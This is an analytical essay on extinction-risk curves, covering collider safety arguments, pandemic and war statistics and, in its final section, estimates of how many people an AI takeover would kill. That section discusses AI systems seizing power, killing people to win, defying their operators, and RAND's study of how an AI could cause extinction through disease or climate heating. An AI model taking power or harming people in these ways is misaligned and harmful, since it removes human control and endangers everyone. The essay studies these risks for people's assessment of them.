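The test sets a limit at H directly, which avoids having to extend a line from small accidents and choose its slope. But it is a million times looser than Kent's 1 in 10¹⁵, and he isn't persuaded that one danger excuses another. Everyone alive will probably die of natural causes within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't defend itself by saying that natural deaths far outnumbered these. Asteroid impacts are also not entirely unavoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. And a thousand activities that each just passed the test would together carry a risk of 1 in a million a year.

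### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, one of the physicists in charge of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly set a much higher limit. During the war, some of his colleagues worried that a bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of this was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is 24,000 expected deaths.

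Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, dismissed Compton's number. In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes an earlier reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Later calculations support him. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, describes a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion that deliberately made fusion reactions far too easy. The reactions still died out after producing less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy.

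It isn't certain that Compton ever set the limit. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe believed that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected such a damaging story. Bethe's objection concerns how likely ignition was, not whether three in a million would have been an acceptable chance.

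### What survival can prove

If the Earth had already been destroyed, we would not be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this weakens any safety argument based on our survival. Even if cosmic disasters were common, every observer would live on a planet that had so far escaped them.

The problem is worst for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming, so nobody can look for places it has already destroyed. Jaffe and colleagues reasoned that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's had not set it off, so the chance that RHIC would was at most 2 in 10³⁶. But nobody would be here to count those collisions if any of them had set it off.

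Tegmark and Bostrom use the age of the Earth instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude from this, with 99.9% confidence, that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years. They take natural collisions to be at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause such a disaster, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10¹² a year for accelerators. That is just under the extended HSE line and a thousand times Kent's limit.

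The method works only for processes that already occur in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology for this reason, and AI systems that escape human control have no natural counterpart either.

By then CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, which puts the supernova bound at roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. They advised finding better arguments. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) drew on results from RHIC. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, had followed the same pattern as those between gold nuclei, so iron looked like a fair substitute. The fireballs were also so hot that a strangelet should melt in them.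 On microscopic black holes, another worry, they argued that if such objects were dangerous, cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed dense stars that still exist. They concluded that there was no danger, but gave no probability.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much confidence does such a conclusion deserve? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write r for the probability in the report, f for the chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and d for the chance of disaster if it does. The overall probability of disaster is then

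$$p = (1 - f)\,r + f\,d$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds about 0.000000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.000001. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

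One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for f, the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being unsound. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw in its safety case.

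The other number, d, is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and it is much harder to judge. A mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make the machine dangerous, and a physicist who finds strangelets absurd may put d far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues reply that such confidence needs its own argument. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, d would still have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive case for a figure that low.

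A limit near 1 in 10¹² is far stricter. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the probability of disaster given the flaw must be below 1 in a billion. In the worked example, the overall risk is 1 in a million whether the report's estimate is 1 in a billion or 1 in 10¹², so refining the calculation further would not change whether the activity complies.

Several independent arguments can justify a lower estimate of the chance of disaster than one argument can. If disaster requires four separate arguments to fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the combined chance is 1 in 10¹². Jaffe and colleagues' four conditions for a killer strangelet have roughly this form. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the arguments share no weakness, and Kent warns that the theoretical case and the astronomical bounds rely on some of the same physics. If a shared assumption has even a 1 in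 a million chance of being false, the total stays below 1 in 10¹² only if the chance of disaster in that case is below 1 in a million.

Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk model against the smaller, more frequent disasters it predicts. Dam engineers can do this, but a risk with a single step at H has no smaller disasters to check against. That leaves having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a team to attack the safety case, which Kent had also suggested. A regulator can require that work, but can't use a chart to confirm that the risk is within a limit of 1 in 10¹².

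Showing that a risk is above such a limit is much easier. Suppose someone has an argument that puts the chance of extinction at 2%, but thinks the argument has only a 50% chance of being sound. Under the formula, the chance of extinction is still at least 1%.

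## Pandemics and wars: heavy tails that stop at world population

Records of epidemics and wars go back about two thousand years. Their death tolls range from a few thousand to more than a hundred million, with no obvious gap. A curve fitted to these data slopes down smoothly and continues past 8 billion deaths to impossible tolls. An analyst has to decide how to handle the impossible part, and one common choice creates a step at H that reflects no evidence about extinction.

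### Seventy-two epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. Covid-19 is counted at only 133,500 deaths because the paper dates from April 2020. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 137.5 million deaths, nearly 40% of the total.

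They then fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. Statisticians call it a generalised Pareto distribution. The share of these epidemics that kill more than N people is

$$Q(N) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{N-u}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where u is the threshold of 200,000, β is a scale of about 1.17 million deaths, and ξ is the tail parameter, which they estimate at 1.62. Far to the right, the curve is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of 1/ξ, or 0.62.

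This is a very heavy tail, meaning that large events are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. An epidemic ten times as large is only about four times as rare, so each factor of ten in size adds about 2.4 times as many expected deaths as the one before. Without an upper limit on size, the total would grow for ever and the average epidemic would kill an infinite number of people. The same is true for any ξ above 1. (The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the true value could be below 1, as Cirillo and Taleb concede.)

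The mean death toll of epidemics cannot be infinite, because no epidemic could kill more than the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020. Cirillo and Taleb therefore call the mean "apparently" infinite. The data resemble an unbounded curve only because no epidemic has come near killing everyone.

### Stretching the scale

Their solution is to replace each death toll Y with a larger number, fit the curve to the larger numbers, and convert back afterwards. The conversion is

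$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

Here L is the smallest toll that counts as an epidemic, and the logarithm is natural. The fraction in brackets is very nearly the share of humanity still alive. When almost everyone survives, φ(Y) is almost the same as Y. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) lists the Black Death's toll as 137.5 million before the transformation and 138.7 million after it. A toll of half of humanity, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion, a toll of 99% becomes 35 billion, and a toll of everyone becomes infinite.

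Each additional 7.7 billion on the stretched scale represents the deaths of 63% of the people still alive. The number of survivors keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the stretched tolls have no upper limit and an unbounded curve can describe them.

Cirillo and Taleb call the average they get after converting back the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. The shadow mean is higher because it includes very large epidemics that the curve allows but that haven't happened yet.

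The 20.1 million estimate is probably too low. Their formula gives this value with a scale of about 211,000, which they derived to describe all 72 epidemics. With β, the scale for epidemics above the threshold, the formula gives about 57 million, four times the sample average.

Cirillo and Taleb had developed the method for wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 and scaled each death toll up to a world population of 7.2 billion. The tail parameter was 1.59, close to the one for epidemics, and the shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample average. The deadliest conflict relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms wars, killed 19% of the people then alive.

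### Three ways to end the curve

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) compares its transformation with two simpler methods, capping and truncation. Capping counts every toll above H as H. Truncation deletes every toll above H and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The table applies each method to the pandemic curve, with ξ = 1.62, β = 1.17 million and H = 7.7 billion. All shares are of epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people.

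| Method | Exactly H | More than 99% of H | Average deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | 0.33% | 0.33% | 64 million |
| Truncation | none | 0.002% | 39 million |
| Log transformation | none | 0.13% | 57 million |

Using one set of parameters for all three is an approximation, since ξ and β come from the transformed data and a truncated curve would need its own fit. The error should be small for capping. Corral found that fitting a power law to the raw tolls gives the same results as fitting it to the transformed tolls, because the transformation changes even the largest toll by less than 1%.

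The methods differ in where they put the 0.33% of epidemics that the unbounded curve places above H. Capping moves them all to H, where they account for 39% of the average death toll. Truncation spreads them over the curve below H in proportion to the probability already there, so nearly all of them become much smaller epidemics. The log transformation moves them to between 63% and 100% of world population.

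Taleb and Cirillo object to truncation because it produces a "cliff", an abrupt end to the curve that makes risk estimates unstable. They also write that truncation gives a higher average than their own method, but with these parameters it gives a lower one.

The "none" for the log transformation holds only if a fraction of a person can survive. About 0.05% of epidemics on the transformed curve leave less than one survivor. Rounding to whole people therefore gives the smooth curve a step at H too, about a seventh as high as the one from capping.

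Even that small step depends on the choice of transformation. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different one. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from the severity s of a disaster, which is the death toll that a power law would give if population were unlimited. With a hard cutoff, the number of deaths D is s or H, whichever is smaller, which is the same as capping. With a soft cutoff,

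$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{H}$$

Under Hanson's soft cutoff, a disaster with a severity equal to world population kills half of humanity, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%. For wars, the chance that everyone dies in a given year is less than 1 in 3 million with this cutoff, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 with his hard cutoff.

Hanson's soft cutoff, applied to the pandemic curve, gives about 3 epidemics per billion that leave less than one survivor, while the log transformation gives about 1 in 2,100. The two methods differ on extinction by a factor of about 180,000, although both end the curve smoothly and they agree to within about 1% on the Black Death, the largest epidemic in the data. We could not tell from any record of past epidemics which method is right.

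Hanson suggests that a hard cutoff suits disasters in which survival depends mainly on how strong the event is, while a soft cutoff suits those in which it also depends on where people live, what they have stored and how healthy they are. If people vary a lot in their resistance, a disaster could plausibly leave a population close to the number needed to recover, which Hanson takes to be about 100 people living near one another. Refuges might then save the species. If people vary little, almost no disaster would leave a population close to that number, so only prevention helps.

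### A step from the fit or from a cause

The 0.33% step in the capped curve is an artefact of the fit. No epidemic in the data killed everyone, and the model contains no process by which one could. The fit assigns a total probability of 0.33% to death tolls above the world population of 7.7 billion, and the cap moves all of that probability to 7.7 billion. With the same fit, doubling the world population would make the step about 35% smaller, but it would not change the chance that a killer strangelet forms in a collider.

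A strangelet would kill everyone through a separate mechanism, as would a hostile AI system in some accounts of AI takeover. The height of the step for either one has to come from an argument about its mechanism, and may be unrelated to how often smaller disasters happen.

The plot alone can't show which kind of step it contains. Suppose an analyst believes that no natural epidemic could kill everyone and truncates the curve at H. She then adds a 0.33% chance, for each large epidemic, that the pathogen is an engineered one that leaves no survivors. Write p for that chance, which is equal to Q(H). Her new curve is

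$$(1-p)\,\frac{Q(N)-p}{1-p} + p = Q(N) \quad \text{for } N \le H$$

Adding a separate probability of extinction from engineered pathogens at world population, H, can produce the same chart as simply capping the data at H. A long flat shelf to the left of H suggests that someone added this probability separately, since a capped curve normally keeps sloping until it drops. A chart without a shelf could have been made either way, so the caption has to state where the step at H comes from.

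The two charts would also support different decisions. In the capped model, making all large epidemics rarer lowers the step in proportion. In the other model, better control of natural outbreaks might not reduce the risk from the engineered pathogen at all.

Even for natural epidemics, the smooth curve may depend on human responses that could fail. Corral describes a simple model in which each infected person infects a certain average number of others. If that number is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early by luck or grows without limit. The model produces a power law, with a slope of 1/2, only when the number is exactly 1. Corral suggests that when an epidemic gets large, people take measures that push the number down towards 1, which could explain a heavy tail. On this account, the curve includes epidemics of intermediate size because people respond in time. An epidemic that no response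 contained would keep growing, but it would produce a step at H only if it infected everyone and killed everyone it infected.

### How much the model decides

In raw deaths, H is 56 times the largest epidemic on record. The gap is much smaller when deaths are measured as a share of the people alive at the time. The Black Death killed about 35% of humanity, equivalent to 2.7 billion people in 2020, and H is less than three times that. Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions hold with or without this rescaling. Corral questions it, asking why the plague of Athens should be measured against the world's population instead of Greece's.

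In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combines wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and measures each by the share of world population it killed. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, so such events have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year. For death tolls above 1%, the frequency of catastrophes that kill a fraction r of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, which gives 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill 10%.

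Extending this rule to r = 1 and capping it there would give a 1 in 5,000 chance each year that everyone dies. Steinhardt's figures give some reason for caution, because the rule already fails for smaller catastrophes. It predicts 0.2 catastrophes a year that kill 0.1% of people, but Steinhardt's figure is 0.08. The curve is flatter on the left than on the right, and it may keep getting steeper past 10%.

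*Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post by Vasco Grilo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gets a far lower figure for war by giving more weight to the steeper part. Grilo uses estimates of the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. He first fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of those years. The median yearly chance of extinction across the fits was zero, and the 95th percentile was about 5%. Grilo rejects the 5% figure because, at that yearly risk, humanity would have had a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁴ of surviving those six centuries.

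He then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller portions of the tail. With nearly half of the years included, the estimated chance of extinction was about 1 in 8,000 a year. When he included only years in which at least 0.1% of humanity died, it fell to about 1 in 100,000. With only the 32 worst years, it was about 1 in 110 billion, roughly 14 million times lower than the first estimate.

Grilo reasonably argues that the points furthest to the right are the best guide to extinction, but the claim that 32 of them are enough for a reliable estimate is doubtful. The worst years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, and successive years of one war are not independent observations. Grilo also corrects for missing deaths, assuming that the historical catalogue contains 4% of conflict deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700. This assumption is based on guesses by Peter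 Brecke, who compiled the catalogue and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

The curve can't steepen mainly because deaths are limited to world population, though Grilo also gives this as a reason. Conflict deaths never reached 1% of world population in any year of the data, and the log transformation changes a toll of 1% by only about 0.5% of its value, so the limit has hardly any effect on tolls this small. Counting by calendar year may matter more, because it divides a long war into several smaller events.

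Epidemics show a similar drift. Corral fitted a plain power law and found a slope of 0.34 when the fit started at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 when it started at about 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest starting points. A log-normal distribution, whose tail gets gradually steeper, would produce this pattern. Corral simulated log-normal data and couldn't distinguish them from the historical record. He concludes only that 72 incomplete observations can't settle whether the log-normal is correct.

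The log-normal makes less difference at H than one might expect. With Corral's parameters, it places about 0.10% of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths beyond 7.7 billion, compared with 0.33% for Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 2.6% for Corral's power law with a slope of 0.34. These differences are large, but much smaller than the factor of 180,000 between the two smooth endings.

Published figures for extinction by pandemic are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method used. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled four centuries of data on large epidemics. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported a further calculation by the team, not included in the paper, that a pandemic that kills everyone is likely within 12,000 years. Cirillo and Taleb's list contains about one epidemic per century above 200,000 deaths. At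 that rate, capping gives one extinction in about 30,000 years, the log transformation one in about 200,000, and Hanson's soft cutoff one in about 40 billion. The list is probably missing large epidemics, since the Black Death is its only entry between 737 and 1485, so the true rates are probably higher.

### Causes that have never operated

All these extrapolations assume that the largest disasters will have the same kinds of causes as the ones in the record. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. We can't learn from past wars how a weapon that didn't exist then would have changed them. Cirillo and Taleb note in their war study that a war in ancient Italy could not have killed anyone in Australia, whereas modern weapons and communications might allow a conflict's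 death toll to reach H.

Survival alone rules out little. Going 600 years without an extinction justifies 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about 0.5%, by the same reasoning that weakened the Moon bounds. For a cause that has existed since 1945, the limit is nearly 4%. A new cause has no track record, so survival sets no limit on its yearly chance.

Grilo replies that weapons also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, yet the curve got steeper. He thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to justify raising the estimate by enough orders of magnitude to give a conflict with AI, biological or nuclear weapons a decent chance of killing everyone. Steinhardt takes a middle position. He looks for features that new technologies share with past catastrophes, such as the ability to copy themselves or to coordinate in pursuit of power, and finds them in engineered pathogens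 and AI. He doesn't think novelty alone puts a technology far above the historical rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has yet killed 1% of humanity.

Grilo's figure is a sensible starting point for wars that resemble past wars, but it is so small that even slight doubt about whether future wars will resemble them can greatly increase the estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some new weapon makes the historical curve irrelevant, and that the chance of extinction in that case is 1 in 100,000 a year. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the total chance is then at least 1 in 10 million a year. That is about 11,000 times Grilo's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the case for which the historical record provides no data.

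## AI takeover: two estimates of how many people would die

No AI system has ever seized power, so there are no death tolls to fit a curve to. Drawing the right-hand end of the plot for AI therefore requires working out what such a system would want and what it could do. In Redwood Research's 2025 notes on fatalities, Ryan Greenblatt concludes that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects 89% of people to die and thinks partial disasters are unlikely. Much of their disagreement is about how an AI with total power would treat people it no longer needs.

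### Greenblatt's 25%

Greenblatt's figures are all conditional on a takeover having happened. He defines extinction as the takeover leaving no human alive within 300 years. He also counts as dead anyone whose mind the AI rewires against their will, or whose brain it scans into a computer, if they would still object after thinking it over. An F-N curve of immediate deaths uses a narrower definition, so the step at H might be somewhat lower than 25% on his view.

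He considers industrial growth the biggest danger. AI systems in charge of the economy might expand it so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials, and people would die as a by-product. He gives this a 25% chance of killing a large part of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

The takeover itself could also kill people, because mass killing might help an AI win or keep power. If growth doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Finally, an AI might actively want people dead, perhaps because its training left it with strange preferences about humans. He thinks this is unlikely, with an 8% chance that it causes many deaths and a 4% chance that it causes extinction.

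The chances of extinction come to about 23% in total, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers he expects 35% of people to die, so the expected share of humanity killed is

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

About half of these expected deaths happen in worlds with survivors. His figures for industrial growth imply an average toll of about 70% of humanity (about 5.6 billion people) when it kills a large part of humanity but not everyone, and roughly 9% (about 750 million) in the milder cases. Both tolls are in the range that Levin thinks should be nearly empty.

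### Why sparing people might be cheap

Greenblatt's main argument is that a powerful AI would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. It would have to build shelters and move people into them, which he thinks would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay would lose the AI some resources because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies pass out of reach, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of what it could eventually use.

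The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a similar figure, between a billionth and a trillionth, in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on causes they barely care about. If AI systems are similar, slight concern for humans would be enough to keep people alive, though perhaps only in a shelter on a ruined planet.

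Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight concern at 85%, and the chance that such concern wouldn't be enough at 20%. The chance that slight concern is both present and sufficient is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or about 70%. It might be insufficient if the AI is impatient, if it never gets around to such a small priority, or if rival AI systems are in a race where any that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources.

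The 85% depends heavily on trade, meaning that an AI might spare people because some other being would reward it for doing so. That being could be an alien civilisation it meets later, or an agent it will never meet but whose choices it can predict (acausal trade). In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at 35%. He put the chance that trade would supply the motive at 75%, provided that the AI accepts this kind of reasoning and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

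Readers who give no weight to such trades are left with the 35%. Slight concern then saves people in only 28% of takeovers instead of 68%. In Greenblatt's original figures, about half of the cases where concern fails end in extinction. At that rate, extinction from industrial growth would rise from 15% to about 36%, and extinction from all causes to about 40%. These reworked figures are not Greenblatt's own view, but he did become more pessimistic. In the same comment, he raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at about 25%.

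### An AI that cares about something else

Some of Greenblatt's readers think he misunderstands how an AI that cared slightly about humans would act. One commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, even if saving the Earth takes only a billionth of the reachable universe, that may be a whole galaxy, and an AI might prefer to use the galaxy for something else.

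Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of its wealth however rich it becomes. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of preference an AI gets from training, and neither side has much evidence.

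Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are far more pessimistic. Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would use the energy in living things and in the Sun, and that taking the Sun's energy would freeze the Earth. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people quickly, because they could build another superintelligence. He notes that horses became much rarer after the car arrived, and that the remaining ones are alive because some people like horses.

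By itself, this shows only what an indifferent AI would do. Soares acknowledges this and separately claims that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something rather like humans, but it might then build an improved imitation and let the actual humans die. He doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

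If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the step at H is almost as high as the probability of takeover. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%. "Billions" could mean two billion or all eight billion, so his figure gives only an upper limit on the step's height.

### Levin's estimate

Levin's figures are not conditional on takeover. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

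Comparing these with Greenblatt's figures requires guessing which outcomes Levin counts as takeovers. If they are the 29% and the 8%, everyone or nearly everyone dies in 78% of takeovers (29/37). Levin says that people's expected chance of dying in a takeover is about 89%. That fits if the average toll in the 8% group is about half of humanity, since 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. The Levin column in the table uses this inference.

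| Given a takeover | Greenblatt | Levin (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or nearly everyone for Levin | 25% | 78% |
| More people survive | 75% | 22% |
| Average share killed when more people survive | 35% | about 50% |
| Expected share killed overall | 51% | 89% |

Only about an eighth of Levin's expected deaths come from the middle group. His step at H should be a little lower than 78%, because a few people survive in the zoo-like outcomes.

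On a chart with 5 centimetres per factor of ten, the steps at 25% and 78% differ in height by 2.5 centimetres. Both percentages are multiplied by the chance of a takeover, and a different estimate of that chance could easily move the steps by more than 2.5 centimetres. Neither writer gives a yearly chance, so a chart with a frequency axis needs that number from another source.

Levin's gap between 1% and 99% of humanity is also narrower on an F-N plot than it sounds. One per cent of humanity is 80 million people, so the gap takes up only the last two factors of ten on the horizontal axis, or 4 centimetres of a chart 20 centimetres wide. Everything to the left belongs to his "under 1%" group, which could include a disaster with 50 million deaths, and he predicts very little about the shape of the curve there.

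A nearly level curve doesn't prove there is a gap either. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, the chance that it kills at least any smaller number of people must be between 25% and 100%, so the curve can fall by at most a factor of four before it reaches H, however many partial disasters Greenblatt expects. Anyone who thinks a takeover is likely to cause extinction will draw a nearly level curve.

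### Resistance and collapse

Levin first argues that people would fight back. He thinks Greenblatt's scenario of death by industrial growth requires an oddly balanced AI, one that cares enough about people to take power without killing them but not enough to mind killing billions afterwards. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before its advantage became decisive, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

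But an AI could already be too powerful for resistance to matter. Greenblatt cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain control, and killing people at the end makes almost no difference to whether they succeed. He also notes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. His critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might have no use for one. People do sometimes give up quickly, though. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about a thousand people in a country of nine million.

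These replies make extinction less likely, but outcomes still cluster around either almost no deaths or almost everyone dying. This is because a bloodless takeover leaves people without power but kills almost no one.

Killing only some people makes more sense if the AI kills in order to win, because it would have no reason to continue once further deaths stopped improving its chances. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would help it more than killing 30%. Soares would presumably answer that the survivors might build a rival. A commenter on his post replies that an advanced AI could assign several AI guards to every living person with few resources.

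People might also defeat an AI, but only after many had died. Roughly 3% of humanity died in the Second World War before the powers that started it were defeated. In Levin's terms, a death toll like that is a middle outcome.

His second argument is that some systems compensate for damage until they break. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but if they are overwhelmed and drug factories close, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if the army loses, massacres follow. Levin expects human defences against a hostile superintelligence to fail in the same way.

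This is a good reason to expect a jump in deaths, but not necessarily a jump to H. Suppose a disease kills 1% of people with treatment and 15% without it. If it infects everyone, the collapse of medicine raises the toll from 80 million to 1.2 billion, which is in the middle of the supposed gap. Most people survived the Black Death, even though medicine could do almost nothing against it. For the jump to end at extinction, something has to keep killing people after the defences fail, including those who live far from any hospital or army.

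Levin also expects some rogue systems to behave irrationally. He observes that when current AI models defy people, they have often slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona, and he thinks a more capable system might turn on humanity even at great risk to itself. This weakens Greenblatt's argument that an AI would give up little by sparing people. But it doesn't clearly support a gap, because an irrational system might attack long before it was strong enough to succeed.

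### How many people survive a plane crash?

Levin argues that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, and compares it with airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill someone, he says, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the people on board. He says this is because very few combinations of speed and angle would kill about half of the passengers. Likewise, he thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

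He is right that most accidents kill nobody. Everyone survived in 94% of American airline accidents between 1983 and 2017, according to official figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, although many were minor and involved turbulence. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that more than 80% of occupants survived in 528 of the 568 accidents between 1983 and 2000. In the other 40, at least a fifth of those on board died.

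The claim about fatal accidents is harder to check. *USA Today* studied 1,268 of them worldwide, and The Durango Herald reports that only 15% of people survived those outside the landing phase in 2000–09. Newser gives a survival rate of 4% for fatal American accidents from 2000 to mid-2013. These averages fit Levin's picture, but they don't show how deaths were spread across crashes. A survival rate of 15% could mean that most crashes killed everyone and a few killed hardly anyone, or that every crash killed 85% of the people aboard.

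The same problem affects a figure that seems to count against him. More than 55% of occupants survived the most serious American accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Survivability of Accidents Involving U.S. Air Carrier Operations, 1983–2000* (2001). A mixture of accidents that killed everyone and accidents that nearly everyone survived could also produce that figure.

Tseng, Lee and Li (2009), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents*, divided the deaths in each accident by the capacity of the aircraft and found that the results were roughly uniform between zero and one, apart from a peak near zero. If this were the share of people on board who died, Levin would be wrong, because a toll of 35–50% would be as common as one of 85–100%. But planes often fly with empty seats, so a crash that kills everyone on a plane that is 60% full appears in these data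 as 60%. The study therefore doesn't show whether Levin is right, and he gives no source for his "roughly half".

In the same study, the number of accidents falls fairly smoothly as the death toll rises from 5 to 200, then drops sharply near the capacity of the largest planes. Because aircraft vary in size, crashes of small planes would fill in the lower part of the curve even if every crash killed all or none of the people on board. There is only one human population, so a gap in the share of people killed would also appear as a gap in the number of deaths.

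A bigger difficulty with the plane crash comparison is that everyone on a crashing plane goes through the same impact within about a second, while the world's population is spread over six inhabited continents and thousands of islands, with very different food supplies and levels of contact with outsiders. The comparison works for an AI that changes the whole planet's climate, but much less well for one that has to hunt people down.

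### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined how an AI could kill people in so many different places. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

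The team considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. They couldn't rule out extinction by disease, though the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate heating could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

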